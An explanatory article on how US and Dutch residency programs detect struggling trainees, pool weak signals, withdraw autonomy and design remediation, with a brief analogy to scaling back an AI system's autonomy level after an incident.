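# Remediating struggling trainees and withdrawing autonomy already granted, in medical training and in AI systems

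## How trainees are given autonomy, and the steps for taking it back

Residency is the stage of medical training between medical school and independent practice. Residents already have medical degrees and look after patients under senior doctors, who leave more of the work to them as the years pass. When a resident falls below the expected standard, the people running the program respond with remediation (extra teaching, assessment and support) and bring back closer supervision. They eventually decide whether the resident returns to ordinary training, gets more time, goes on probation or leaves. People who deploy AI systems face a similar problem when a system they have allowed to act on its own causes an incident or starts doing its work badly.

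### Who supervises, and who judges

In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programs and sets their rules. ACGME (2026) counted 167,083 doctors in training in the 2024–2025 academic year. Of these, 137,432 were in specialty programs such as surgery or pediatrics. The rest were fellows, who have finished one specialty and are training in a narrower branch of it. The length of residency depends on the specialty. ACGME (2025) requires 36 months for pediatrics. Dutch general practitioners also train for three years, and hospital specialists for four and a half to six, according to Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook (2024), in *Dutch dismissal practices*.

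Every patient has an attending physician, a fully qualified doctor who remains responsible for the care even when a resident delivers it. Residents move between wards and clinics every few weeks or months, so each attending sees only part of a resident's work. The program director, the faculty member with authority over the whole program, has to judge residents from these partial views, with help from a clinical competency committee. ACGME requires the committee to have at least three faculty members. They review all the residents' evaluations at least twice a year and advise the director, who has the final say on evaluation and promotion. The director may sit on the committee, but ACGME tells programs to consider whether that is wise, since the director is also supposed to be the resident's advocate and confidante.

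ACGME sorts what a doctor must be able to do into six competencies:

- patient care and procedural skills
- medical knowledge
- interpersonal and communication skills
- professionalism, which includes integrity, respect for others and accountability to patients
- practice-based learning and improvement, which means examining one's own work and getting better at it
- systems-based practice, which means getting things done for a patient within the wider health system

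Every specialty has its own Milestones for each competency, which describe what a resident can do at successive stages of development, usually on five levels, as ten Cate notes in *Entrustment as Assessment*. ACGME calls Milestones ratings formative, meaning that they are meant to show what a resident still has to learn. But residents have good reason to see a low rating as more than advice, because ACGME also tells program directors to use the Milestones as a guide when judging how much authority a resident should have, and again at the end of training to confirm that the resident can practise alone.

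### Supervision levels, and one activity followed through them

ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), which apply to every specialty, require programs to use three levels of supervision. In direct supervision, the supervising physician is physically present for the key portions of the encounter or follows it live over a remote link, though a specialty's review committee may remove the remote option. In indirect supervision, the supervisor is neither watching nor listening but is immediately available to give guidance and to step in and supervise directly. In oversight, the loosest level, the supervisor reviews the care and gives feedback after the resident has delivered it.

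The right level of supervision depends on the patient as well as the resident. A supervisor may watch more closely because a patient is unusually sick, and this need not be a judgment of the resident. When autonomy is withdrawn, the supervisor watches more closely because of something about the resident, and continues to do so from one patient to the next.

A first-year resident admitting patients to hospital at night must start under direct supervision, with a supervisor present while the resident takes the history, examines the patient and decides on a plan. After assessing the resident, the program may approve indirect supervision, in which the resident admits the patient alone but can reach a supervisor by phone at once. ACGME requires the program to set guidelines on when the resident must call, and a patient who might need intensive care would be an obvious case. A year or two later,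 the attending may only review the admission the next morning and give feedback, which is called oversight. By then the resident is probably also supervising first-year residents' admissions, as ACGME expects of senior residents. After graduation, the physician admits patients unsupervised. Some limits during training are quite specific. In pediatrics, for example, a first-year resident may take calls from worried parents while at work in the hospital or clinic, but not from home.

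Specialists in medical education call a piece of work like the night admission an entrustable professional activity. *Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills* (ten Cate and Schumacher, 2022) defines it as a unit of professional practice that a program can fully entrust to someone who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. It has a beginning and an end, other people can observe it, and only qualified people may do it. A competency is a feature of a person, whereas an entrustable professional activity is work that somebody has to do. A program that has granted autonomy activity by activity can withdraw it the same way. For example, a resident could lose unsupervised night admissions but still work unsupervised in the outpatient clinic.

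The supervisor also now asks whether this resident can do this activity without supervision, rather than how good the resident is. Ten Cate describes a five-level scale for the answer, which runs from being present and observing, through acting under direct and then indirect supervision, to unsupervised practice and finally supervising juniors. His four conditions for trust are ability, integrity, reliability and humility, by which he means knowing one's limits and being willing to ask for help. Humility matters a lot on the night admission, since a supervisor who is only available by phone mostly hears about trouble when the resident calls.

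Supervisors make ad hoc entrustment decisions every day, each about a particular patient at a particular time, and can undo one by not repeating it. A summative entrustment decision formally gives the trainee standing permission to do an activity, along with a duty to do it, and someone has to revoke it if things go wrong.

In practice, programs often make no formal decision to grant autonomy, or make one that doesn't change supervision. Ten Cate and Schumacher criticise Canada's national training model, Competence by Design, in which programs used entrustment decisions to promote trainees to the next stage without necessarily supervising them any less. They also point to internal medicine programs where everyone presumes that residents are ready for the responsibilities of their stage, so attendings never actively decide whether they are. Withdrawing autonomy is probably harder in programs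 like these, because there is no earlier judgment about the particular resident and activity to revise.

### The ladder of responses

When a resident falls behind, programs have a fairly standard series of increasingly serious measures, though the names for them are less standard. *Struggling Learner*, a guide for directors of pediatric residencies by Goodrich, Orlov and colleagues, advises them to check with their own institution what a given letter should be called. "On the record" can refer either to the program's own file on the resident, which should contain documentation from the start, or to what a future employer, licensing board or certifying board will learn.

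Programs handle **informal help** themselves, with measures such as a mentor, more frequent feedback or assigned reading. ACGME requires the program director or a designee to make a plan, with input from the clinical competency committee, for any resident who is failing to progress. The resident may get a "letter of expectation" or something similar. Programs typically do not report this step externally.

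The director starts **formal remediation** when informal help has not worked, or when performance or conduct no longer meets the program's requirements. The director tells the resident in person and in writing, and the resident signs to acknowledge the notice. The director also informs the graduate medical education office, which oversees all the residencies at an institution. From this stage on, the program may have to mention the remediation in later reference letters. Goodrich and colleagues add that a program generally does not have to report remediation that the resident completes successfully, though this depends on the problem.

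A resident who misses the goals of the remediation plan may be put on probation, a formal status with conditions, a deadline and the possibility of dismissal. The director decides after consulting the graduate medical education office, which may want much fuller documentation before agreeing. Probation may have to be reported for years afterwards.

**Non-promotion and non-renewal.** ACGME requires programs to judge at least once a year whether each resident is ready for the next year of training. A resident who is not ready may have to repeat work and finish late, and in pediatrics the program must report the extension to the American Board of Pediatrics, which certifies pediatricians. The program can also decline to renew the resident's yearly contract, which ends their training there. That decision usually involves the graduate medical education office, the designated institutional official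 (the person in charge of all the institution's residencies) and often lawyers. Dutch general practice has an intermediate option that Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook call conditional passing. The resident moves up a year but must meet set conditions, usually within three to six months, or the training ends.

**Dismissal** involves the same people, and the resident leaves before the contract ends. According to Garvey (2026), in *Can physicians get fired or dismissed from residency training?*, a program may dismiss a resident immediately for abusive or illegal behavior, while dismissal for poor performance comes at the end of a long process that includes feedback and remediation. Either way, there is a record outside the program, because the director must supply documentation of the resident's training when the resident leaves.

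The director must follow the institution's grievance and due process policies when suspending a trainee, declining to promote one, or taking any more serious action. A draft revision that ACGME (2026) posted for comment on 8 September would make this duty part of a general one to comply with institutional policy, starting in July 2028.

### How many struggle, and how many leave

Dismissal is rare. In the 2023–2024 academic year, US programs dismissed 298 residents (0.2%) and 24 fellows, according to Garvey. Another 705 residents and 233 fellows withdrew. ACGME's *Data Resource Book, Academic Year 2024-2025* (2025) reports that 2,531 residents and fellows left a program early in 2023–2024. Of these, 48.8% transferred to another program, 37.1% withdrew and 12.7% were dismissed. The rest died or reached the end without meeting the requirements.

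Struggling is far more common. Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook cite earlier studies in which about 4–7% of residents struggled in internal medicine, 18–21% in surgery and related specialties, and 9–23% in general practice. Goodrich and colleagues found that 2% to 31% of residents required remediation in studies of surgical specialties, internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. For pediatrics, they cite a 2013 survey of program directors, who put the figure at up to 12%.

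The published percentages don't show that surgeons in training are three or four times as likely as internists in training to be bad at their job. Remediation has no standard definition. The usual one covers any goal-directed teaching, supervision or assistance beyond the normal amount, given in response to poor performance. A study that counts a few extra sessions with a mentor will report a much higher percentage than one that counts only formal letters. "Struggling" is defined even more loosely, and the Dutch figures include residents whose trouble was temporary. The share of residents who struggle or need remediation in one year will also be smaller than the share over a whole residency. Programs can only count the residents they notice. Dutch general practice holds quarterly progress meetings and follows its residents' aptitude throughout training, so some of its high figure may come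 from closer monitoring. There may still be real differences between specialties, but we can't tell from the published percentages how large they are.

The dismissal figure also needs care because it covers a single year. ACGME (2024) counted 133,776 residents in specialty programs in 2023–2024, which makes the annual rate 0.22%. At a constant rate, roughly 0.7% of residents would be dismissed over a three-year residency. This is close to the mean of 0.6% across studies that Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook report (range 0.1% to 2.6%). So even over a whole residency, only a small fraction of struggling residents are dismissed. Successful remediation could explain this, but so could supervisors passing residents they privately think are below standard, which medical educators call "failure to fail".

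Some of the gap may also come from residents who resign because they expect to be dismissed, whom the annual count would record as withdrawn. The program has a reason to accept such a resignation, since it avoids an appeal. ACGME sorts residents who leave early into five groups (transferred, withdrawn, dismissed, deceased and unsuccessfully completed). None of these is for residents whose contracts the program declined to renew, so they must be counted in one of the five.

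We don't know how many withdrawals are really dismissals. Garvey lists many ordinary reasons for leaving, such as moving away, caring for a sick relative or choosing a career that needs no residency. If one in ten of the 705 withdrawals was really a dismissal, the true number of dismissals for the year would be about 370 instead of 298. If half were, it would be about 650, which is more than double but still under half a percent of residents.

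### Autonomy levels for AI systems

An AI system's autonomy level is the set of actions it may take without a person approving them first. A system that writes software might only propose changes at one level, make them itself and have a person review them afterwards at a higher level, and release them to users without review at a higher level still. These levels roughly match direct supervision, oversight and independent practice in medical training. Withdrawing autonomy means moving the system back to a level where people approve more of what it does. Reinstalling an earlier version of the system is a separate step, which can leave its permissions unchanged.

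A well-designed process for withdrawing autonomy from an AI system after an incident or a fall in performance might borrow the residency ladder's gradual steps, its written conditions and its decisions about single activities. But residency programs designed these for one person who learns over months and has a career to lose, so some of them may make little sense for an AI system.

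## Noticing that a trainee is struggling

Programs usually learn that a resident is struggling from hints rather than a single clear event. A comment on an evaluation form may be lukewarm, or a nurse may prefer to page someone else. Most hints also have an innocent explanation, and because residents change wards every few weeks, different people notice different ones.

### The sources of warning

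Nelsen, Mills and colleagues, in *How Do Programs Identify, Support, and Track Resident Remediation?*, surveyed US pediatric residencies in the winter of 2021–2022, and 99 of 199 replied. Of these, 89 had remediated a resident in the past five years. All 89 used the judgment of the clinical competency committee to identify residents who needed remediation, and nearly all used rotation evaluations (98.9%) and direct observation (96.6%). Fewer used feedback from several kinds of colleague (70.8%) or the in-training exam (41.6%). These figures don't show which sources work, and a director may rely on a form mainly because it is already in the file.

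In direct observation, a supervisor watches the resident examine a patient or explain a diagnosis. The supervisor can see immediately and exactly where the work goes wrong, for instance when a resident reaches the right diagnosis after skipping half the examination. Observation misses whatever the resident does alone, and people probably take more care when they know that someone is watching. It also doesn't happen often enough. Smith, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Successful Implementation of a Direct Observation Program in an Ambulatory Block Rotation*, describe consistent observation as a significant challenge for residency programs. Supervisors also watch less as residents earn autonomy, just when residents' mistakes are more likely to reach patients.

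Attendings fill in end-of-rotation forms after working with a resident for some weeks. The forms can catch patterns that a single observation would miss, such as habitual lateness, but attendings rarely give low scores. *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms* (Anderson, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) covered three programs in internal medicine and anesthesia. Fewer than 1% of more than 77,000 scores were below average, according to the summary in *FEAR* (Wilson, Gray and colleagues, 2026). Even a low score may not show what is wrong. In one internal medicine program, the scores for nine different skills rose and fell together so closely that a single overall impression accounted for 86% of the variation. The resident has also usually moved to another ward by the time the director reads the forms.

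The in-training exam is a written test of medical knowledge, usually held once a year. It is a useful check on the forms because it doesn't depend on whether an attending likes the resident. But it can't detect rudeness, dishonesty or a failure to call for help, and a knowledge gap that opens just after one exam may stay hidden until the next. The main problem is often something other than knowledge. In a 2023 survey of US family medicine program directors, 45.1% named professionalism as the competency that most often needed remediation, and 25.2% named medical knowledge.

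Nurses and patients see some of what attendings miss, such as how quickly a resident answers a call at night and how the resident talks to people when no senior doctor is in the room. They are usually less able to judge whether the resident chose the right treatment. Programs that collect this feedback on a schedule will learn of a problem at the next collection. An unprompted complaint arrives sooner, though usually after somebody has had a bad experience.

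Critical incidents, meaning serious errors and near misses, are hard to ignore, and programs usually learn of them quickly, but they are a poor way to find struggling residents, partly because good supervision prevents them. Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook studied 70 dismissed Dutch residents who appealed. Programs had accused up to a quarter of them of endangering patients, but none had put a patient's health at risk, probably because their supervisors were vigilant. A resident may therefore have a clean record largely because of the attending's supervision. A single incident can also result from bad luck or a badly staffed night.

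Residents may know that something is wrong before anyone else does, so self-referral could be the earliest warning, but they have strong reasons to keep quiet. Lanier, Muller-Juge and colleagues (2021), in *Management of residents in difficulty*, held focus groups with six residents, seven chief residents and seven attendings at a Geneva hospital, and interviewed the physician in charge. The residents called the subject taboo and feared that admitting to difficulty would harm their careers. They also tended to blame difficulties on workload and assume that everybody had them. None of the six was known to be struggling, because the researchers thought it would be too stigmatizing to interview residents who were.

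Some struggling residents also don't know they are struggling. *Unprofessional behaviour of GP residents leading to a dismissal dispute* covers 24 Dutch general practice trainees who challenged their dismissal. Most lacked self-awareness or failed to benefit from feedback. People who fight a dismissal are probably an extreme group, but the finding suggests that self-referral works better for a resident who is depressed or overwhelmed than for one who thinks the supervisors are wrong.

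### How a committee pools weak signals

A competency committee, the faculty group that reviews every resident's assessments, can consider these hints together. In an illustrative example with invented probabilities, one resident in ten struggles, which is within the 7–15% range that Lanier and colleagues cite. Six supervisors work with a given resident, and each independently records a concern with probability 0.30 if the resident struggles and 0.05 if not.

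A concern is six times as likely to come from working with a struggling resident (0.30 / 0.05), so each one multiplies the odds that the resident struggles by 6. Each supervisor who records nothing multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after *k* concerns they are (1/9) × 6^*k* × 0.74^(6−*k*). For 1,000 residents this gives:

| Concerns recorded | Struggling residents | Other residents | Chance that a resident in this row struggles |
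|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 662 | 2% |
| 1 | 30 | 209 | 13% |
| 2 | 32 | 27 | 54% |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| 4 or more | 7 | fewer than 1 | 99% |

One concern barely changes the estimate from its starting point of 10%, since five other supervisors saw nothing worth recording. An attending who decides that a doubt probably means nothing is therefore often right. But if three attendings each keep such a doubt to themselves, the program misses a resident who almost certainly needs help.

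The committee also has to decide how many concerns should prompt action. If it looks into everyone with at least two, it finds 58 of the 100 struggling residents, along with about 30 who are fine. Lowering the threshold to one finds 88, but the committee then has to check about 240 residents who are fine. The other 12 struggling residents draw no concerns, so no threshold will find them. A sensible committee would probably ask for a few extra observations after one concern and consider formal steps only after several.

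The calculation assumes that supervisors judge independently, but often they don't. Dudek, Marks and Regehr (2005), in *Failure to Fail*, found that supervisors who suspect a trainee is failing often ask colleagues how earlier rotations went. Suppose two supervisors have recorded concerns, but the second only repeated the first. The committee then has five independent judgments, one of them a concern, and the chance that the resident is struggling is about 16%. Counting both concerns would put it at 54%. If three supervisors have recorded concerns and two only repeated the first, the chance is about 21%, but counting all three would put it at 91%.

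Talking to each other can also lead supervisors to drop their concerns. One supervisor told Dudek and colleagues that hearing everyone else call a resident a star would make him or her very nervous about failing that resident. In the example, if every supervisor who found that no one else shared a concern dropped it, the share of struggling residents with a clean file would rise from 12% to 42%.

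Supervisors still have reason to talk to each other, since a warning from the last ward can protect patients on the next one. But it would help if the committee collected written judgments before the discussion starts and asked each supervisor what they saw in person. Even then, supervisors can make the same mistake without talking, for example because they share a bias about which residents look competent.

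### Why supervisors pass weak trainees

The example also depends on supervisors writing down what they think, and many don't. Dudek and colleagues interviewed 21 attendings in medicine and surgery at the University of Ottawa about why. Most were confident that they could recognize a failing trainee. The most common obstacle was that they had kept no notes, so they had nothing to point to when the form was due. Others knew that calling a resident lazy would not be enough, but couldn't name the behavior that had given them that impression.

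Supervisors also dreaded appeals. One described a resident who appealed through five levels over a couple of years and lost at every one, which was "nice but the experience was awful." Finally, many felt they could not fail someone without being able to offer help. Dudek and colleagues thought this worry rested partly on a misunderstanding, because the supervisors were treating remediation as their own job rather than the program director's and seemed to overestimate how much one failing evaluation would count.

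Sympathy can also make supervisors reluctant to record poor performance. The Geneva supervisors were afraid of harming residents' careers, and one chief resident admitted to having trouble at the end of the year "writing things as they truly are." In *The stigma of underperformance in assessment and remediation*, a supervisor explains that supervisors find it hard to give low marks because trainees are used to high ones and struggle with anything lower. Financial pressure on the hospital may add to this reluctance. The physician in charge in Geneva pointed out that a resident in difficulty sees fewer patients and needs more supervision, while management reviewed the division's finances every three months.

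Gingerich, Sebok-Syer and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing but not believing*, argue that many supervisors take some time to recognize that a trainee is failing. They interviewed 22 physicians in British Columbia, none of them surgeons, about trainees who had done badly. The physicians believed that anyone who had got through medical selection could learn, so poor performance surprised them and they looked for another explanation. They supervised more closely and taught more, and concluded that something was really wrong only when the trainee still did not progress. The physicians disliked the word "incompetent" so much that the researchers switched to "underperformance."

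How a program should respond depends on why supervisors don't report a struggling trainee. If they know the trainee is struggling but keep quiet, the program can help by backing them in appeals and teaching them what to write. If they don't yet believe what they are seeing, they have no judgment to report, so the program has to ask them, before anyone has reached a verdict, to describe plainly what happened.

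Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, cite an experiment in which 17.7% of assessors passed a simulated trainee whose performance experts had judged clearly unsatisfactory. The assessors did not know the trainee and did not have to deliver the result in person, so fear of an awkward conversation can't fully explain why they passed the trainee. Both accounts are probably true of some supervisors. The Ottawa and British Columbia interviews show the reasons supervisors give, but with only 43 people at two universities, they can't show how common each reason is. The barriers do seem to be widespread. Yepes-Rios, Dudek and colleagues (2016), in *The failure to fail underperforming trainees in health professions education*, reviewed 28 publications from medicine, nursing and dentistry and found similar barriers in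 all three.

Scarff and colleagues asked Australian dermatology supervisors about passing weak trainees, and 61 of 135 replied. Six of the 48 who answered the relevant question (12.5%) admitted that in the past year they had passed a trainee who should have failed, and eight of 45 (18%) had given a higher score than the trainee deserved. The six reported more discomfort with assessing people than the others did, averaging 3.38 against 2.35 on a five-point scale. Six people is a very small group, and some supervisors may not have wanted to admit passing a weak trainee, even anonymously.

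Wilson and colleagues' survey is much larger. In spring 2024 they asked 705 US family medicine program directors about the previous three years, and 320 responded:

- 56.4% agreed that their faculty were reluctant to give feedback that residents might see as critical, and 48.9% that fear of retaliation was a barrier to honest evaluation.
- 19.8% had at least once failed to remediate a resident because of insufficient documentation, and 11.7% had failed to dismiss one for the same reason.
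- 23.2% had graduated a resident who they believed should have had remediation or some other reportable action.
- 28.5% had seen a resident appeal a decision, 18.6% had received a formal complaint and 5.2% had faced a civil lawsuit.

So the fear has some basis, but programs whose directors reported more fear among faculty did not have significantly more appeals, complaints and lawsuits (r = 0.106). They more often failed to remediate or dismiss residents (r = 0.303). One reading is that faculty respond to stories about retaliation as much as to their own experience of it. The survey can't show whether this is right, because the directors reported what they thought their faculty feared.

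Suppose that supervisors in the earlier example become more reluctant to record concerns. They now record one about a struggling resident with probability 0.10 instead of 0.30, and about any other resident with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05. Then 53% of struggling residents have no concerns on file, but the probability that a resident with a single concern is struggling rises from 13% to 41%. A committee should therefore take one negative comment seriously where attendings almost never write any.

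Programs have mostly tried to fix this by getting supervisors to write more and better assessments. Alford, Schiller and Patterson describe an academic emergency department that wanted written assessments for every medical student shift and half of resident shifts. Between 2020 and 2024 it set targets for faculty, counted the assessments in their annual evaluations, tracked them on a dashboard and eventually tied them to pay. This approach directly addresses missing documentation, but it helps much less when a supervisor fears an appeal, because that supervisor can meet the target with favorable assessments.

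Dudek and colleagues proposed workshops on what to document, and an office that would advise supervisors from the first sign of trouble and support them through an appeal. Yepes-Rios and colleagues found that supervisors fail trainees more readily when colleagues and the institution back them, and when the trainee has options after failing. Most of this evidence comes from supervisors describing what would help them. Gingerich and colleagues note that the problem has persisted despite strategies to address it.

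Supervisors may also be failing fewer trainees because more trainees are improving in time. Rudland and Rennie (2022), in *Failure to fail*, comment on a study that found fewer low evaluations over 15 years, with junior faculty giving fewer than senior faculty. They suggest that clearer goals and feedback midway through a placement may be helping learners improve, but also that supervisors who have neglected a learner may be reluctant to fail that learner.

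### When programs notice

In national surveys, family medicine residency directors in the United States reported recognizing struggling residents later in training in 2023 than in 2017. The share who said they usually first recognized a resident's need for remediation in the first half of the intern year (the first year of residency) fell from 46.0% to 22.3%, while the share naming the second half rose from 39.2% to 56.1%. The surveys included 267 directors in 2017 and 271 in 2023, and the difference is too large to put down to chance.

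Faculty may have become slower to notice trouble or more reluctant to report it. Wilson and colleagues' findings would fit that explanation, but their survey covers a single period and can't show whether fear has grown. Another possibility, raised in the papers on the timing surveys, is that residents' professionalism problems have become milder and so take longer to surface. More residents also remediated successfully in 2023, which would fit with milder problems.

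They also suggest, partly from their own experience, that programs now give residents more time to improve before starting formal remediation. If so, faculty may notice problems as early as before but label them later. The survey can't separate later noticing from later labeling, because it measured when programs recognized a need for remediation, which involves both noticing a problem and deciding that it calls for remediation.

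The pandemic is another possible explanation. Many residents in 2023 had spent part of medical school on online electives, and family medicine residents in 2020–2023 scored roughly 1.25 years behind earlier residents on the in-training exam. A weak resident stands out less when the whole class is behind, and programs may have lowered their standards for everyone.

Finally, the surveys reached mostly different people, since most of the 2023 respondents had not been program directors in 2017. The response rate also fell from 53.0% to 37.9%, and all respondents answered from memory.

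The shift toward informal help seems the most likely of these explanations, since it requires no change in residents' ability or in how well supervisors notice problems. Programs could check by comparing the date of the first written concern about each resident with the date remediation began. If the first concerns still come in autumn, faculty are noticing problems as early as before, but remediation is starting later.

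Late recognition isn't always a mistake. Among the 89 pediatric programs in Nelsen and colleagues' survey that had remediated a resident in the previous five years, 81% had remediated first-year residents, 79% second-year residents and 35% third-year residents. Some of these residents probably coped well until they had to run a team or work with a supervisor who was available only by phone.

### What a low rating predicts

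*Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (Papadakis, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) examined whether poor ratings in training were linked to discipline later in a doctor's career. It followed 66,171 doctors who entered US internal medicine residencies between 1990 and 2000 and later became certified in the specialty. The group had already shown that doctors disciplined by licensing boards were more likely to have behaved unprofessionally in medical school. The 2008 study used the ratings that program directors had to submit every year, including a nine-point rating for professionalism.

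By November 2006, state licensing boards had disciplined 638 of these doctors, or about 1%. Boards disciplined doctors who had received a professionalism rating of 4 or lower at 1.7 times the rate of other doctors (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio 1.3 to 2.2), after adjustment for exam scores and other characteristics. Each standard deviation increase in certification exam score was associated with a 35% lower rate of discipline among graduates of American and Canadian medical schools, and a 9% lower rate among graduates of other schools.

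The absolute risk was low, though. During the study, boards disciplined 68 of the 3,184 doctors with a low professionalism rating (2.1%), compared with 0.9% of the rest. Of the 638 disciplined doctors, 570 had never had a low rating. Papadakis and colleagues also report that risk fell from 4.0% for the lowest professionalism rating to 0.5% for the highest. The 4.0% is uncertain, however, because directors gave only 126 residents a rating of 1 to 3 after the first year, and 4.0% of 126 is five doctors.

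The real link between poor performance in training and poor practice could be stronger than this. The study left out residents who never became certified, who probably included many of the weakest. To sit the certification exam, residents needed satisfactory ratings, meaning at least a 4. Program directors privately regarded a 4 as marginal, which looks a lot like failure to fail. Disciplinary action is also a crude measure of bad doctoring. The largest group of disciplined doctors, 138 of the 638, had failed to meet educational requirements such as continuing medical education, and licensing boards never hear about a lot of poor care.

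Papadakis and colleagues call unprofessional behavior in residency a weak signal for a rare event, later discipline by a licensing board, and say that programs should not use professionalism ratings as a screening test. They also do not think the evidence justifies dismissing residents because a board might discipline them years later. They say programs should base promotion on whether the resident meets current standards, including the standard for professionalism.

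## Finding the cause and writing a remediation plan

A low rating can show that a resident is below standard but rarely why. Suppose a first-year resident keeps presenting night admissions badly. The histories are long and unstructured, and one morning the attending notices that the list of possible diagnoses leaves out a dangerous one. The resident may not know enough medicine, or may know it but be unable to use it at the bedside. The resident may also be disorganized, careless or ill, or may have had nine patients to admit on an understaffed night. The presentations could sound much the same in every case, so the program has to find the cause before it can choose a remedy.

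### Six causes of the same poor admission

| Cause | What would point to it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong answers to factual questions, low exam scores | Reading and practice questions aimed at the gaps |
| Faulty reasoning | Good exam scores, but irrelevant detail in histories, too many tests, trouble ranking possible diagnoses | Practice on cases with a coach who listens to the resident think aloud |
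| Disorganization | Sound decisions about one patient, late or forgotten tasks with six | Task lists, templates, observed practice in ordering the night's work |
| Conduct | Notes describing examinations that never took place, unanswered pages, rudeness to nurses | Feedback on specific events, clear expectations, guided reflection |
| Illness or distress | A fall from an earlier good standard, absences, exhaustion | Medical or psychological care, leave if needed, and help with the work itself |
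| Badly run workplace | Other residents stumble on the same ward, and this one does well elsewhere | Changes to workload, staffing or supervision |

The signs of knowledge and reasoning deficits come mostly from Houston Methodist's *Struggling Learner Assessment*, a form for supervisors that describes how each kind of deficit appears.

Supervisors often mistake a reasoning problem for a knowledge problem. Dhaliwal (2014), in *Capsule Commentary on Guerrasio and Aagaard*, calls "read more, see more" one of the most common comments to trainees who struggle with reasoning, and says it doesn't work. A resident who already knows the signs of a blood clot in the lung, but didn't think of one at the bedside, gains little from reading another chapter about them. The exam record is a quick check, because someone who has comfortably passed every licensing exam probably doesn't lack knowledge. Some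 residents have both problems, and then the program has to address the knowledge gap first, because reasoning exercises are of little use to someone who doesn't know the diseases.

Treating a resident's illness may not be enough to fix problems in their clinical work. *Mental Health Conditions Among Struggling GME Learners* (2020) describes the University of Virginia's approach in graduate medical education (GME). A physician who specializes in remediation assesses each trainee and refers anyone who may have a mental health condition to a psychologist. The university also offers all of them remediation for the clinical problem.

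A program director may be slowest to see a workplace cause because the director is partly responsible for the workplace. A quick way to check for one is to ask how the other residents on the same ward are doing.

### What the University of Colorado found

The University of Colorado School of Medicine received 151 referrals to its remediation program between 2006 and 2012. *Learner deficits and academic outcomes of medical students, residents, fellows* (Guerrasio, Garrity and Aagaard, 2014) reports that most of the people referred had more than one deficit, most commonly in medical knowledge, clinical reasoning (working out what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it) and professionalism. *Methods and Outcomes for the Remediation of Clinical Reasoning* (Guerrasio and Aagaard, 2014) reports that 53 of the 151 (35%) had trouble with clinical reasoning: 29 medical students, 19 residents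 and five fellows. Only 12 of the 53 had no other deficit.

A remediation specialist, a doctor with extra training in education, interviewed each learner about every competency and about psychiatric illness, substance abuse, learning disabilities and stress. The specialist and the learner then went through the interview, the academic record and any observations or chart reviews, sometimes with a psychiatrist or the program director. They identified the deficits by consensus and arranged more assessments when they couldn't agree. Because the learner helped make the diagnosis, it was probably harder for them to dismiss it later as someone else's opinion.

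Professionalism deficits became steadily more common at higher levels of training. Medical students were more likely than the others to have problems with mental well-being. Men struggled more than women with communication and mental well-being.

These figures describe people who had already been referred, so they don't give the odds for the next struggling resident. Directors' own reports also differ. In a 2022 national survey that Goodrich and colleagues cite, 73% of pediatric program directors named professionalism as an area requiring formal remediation, 67% named medical knowledge and only 10% named patient care. The patient care figure is surprisingly low given that a third of Colorado's referrals had trouble reasoning about patients. One explanation is that ACGME's six competencies have no separate heading for reasoning, so directors may record poor reasoning as a lack of knowledge.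 Colorado could distinguish the two because it split patient care into clinical skills, clinical reasoning, and time management and organization.

### Where clinical reasoning goes wrong

Swatan, Ummah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Strategies for remediating clinical reasoning skill deficits in underperforming residents*, using an existing framework that divides clinical reasoning into seven domains. The domains are easiest to see in a single patient, such as a hypothetical 62-year-old woman who becomes breathless a week after a hip operation.

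- **Information gathering:** the resident asks when the breathlessness began, notices the recent surgery and examines her legs.
- **Hypothesis generation:** early in the conversation, the resident thinks of a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia and heart failure.
- **Problem representation:** the resident condenses the case into one sentence, such as "an older woman with sudden breathlessness and one swollen leg, a week after hip surgery".
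- **Differential diagnosis:** the resident ranks the possible diagnoses.
- **Leading diagnosis:** the resident commits to a clot as the most likely.
- **Diagnostic justification:** the resident explains which findings support a clot and which count against it.
- **Management and treatment:** the resident orders a scan and decides whether to start a blood thinner before the result comes back.

Swatan and colleagues also list four sources of error, which explain why the reasoning broke down at the point the domains identify. Suppose the resident diagnoses pneumonia and misses the clot. A resident with inadequate knowledge doesn't know that surgery makes clots more likely. One with faulty data gathering knows this but never asks about surgery or looks at the legs. One with faulty data processing has all the facts but gives them the wrong weight. One with impaired metacognition, meaning poor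 monitoring of one's own thinking, settles on pneumonia within a minute and never asks what else it could be.

A finished note won't usually show which of these happened, so coaches ask residents to reason aloud. *A Targeted Clinical Reasoning Remediation Program for Residents and Fellows in Need*, by Parsons, Dreicer and colleagues, describes how a coach in the Virginia program takes the trainee through a case, stopping repeatedly to ask the reason for each decision. Of 114 trainees referred between 2017 and 2022, 38 had reasoning as their main problem. Coaches traced the problem to hypothesis generation in 16 of them, problem representation in seven, data gathering in six, management in six, and refining the list of hypotheses in three. The program did not check whether two coaches would give the same trainee the same label, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They suggest that many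 of these trainees went wrong in the first minutes with a patient, before they had possible diagnoses to compare.

### Colorado's ten steps

Guerrasio and Aagaard designed a plan that breaks reasoning into small written tasks. Every learner with a reasoning deficit went through the same steps at their own speed.

1. The teacher shows the learner ways to build a list of possible diagnoses: by the part of the body (pain in the upper right abdomen), by the disease process (anemia) or by organ system (shortness of breath).
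2. The learner practices making lists from only four facts: age, gender, race or ethnicity, and main complaint. List A contains everything the learner can think of, list B the four or five most likely diagnoses, and list C the two or three that a doctor would least want to miss. The learner checks the lists against a reference and discusses them with senior faculty or the remediation specialist.
3. For each diagnosis on lists B and C, the learner writes down the questions that would make it more or less likely. After feedback, the learner considers which questions were missing and which were unnecessary.
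4. The learner does the same for the physical examination, writing down each maneuver and the sign it is looking for.
5. The learner gets several copies of one patient's history and examination, without test results, and writes a different diagnosis at the top of each copy. On each, the learner marks supporting findings in green and contrary findings in red, and crosses out distractions.
6. Using the same case, the learner makes a table of findings against diagnoses. Up arrows mean that a finding supports a diagnosis and down arrows that it counts against it, with more arrows for stronger evidence. An equals sign means that the finding makes no difference.
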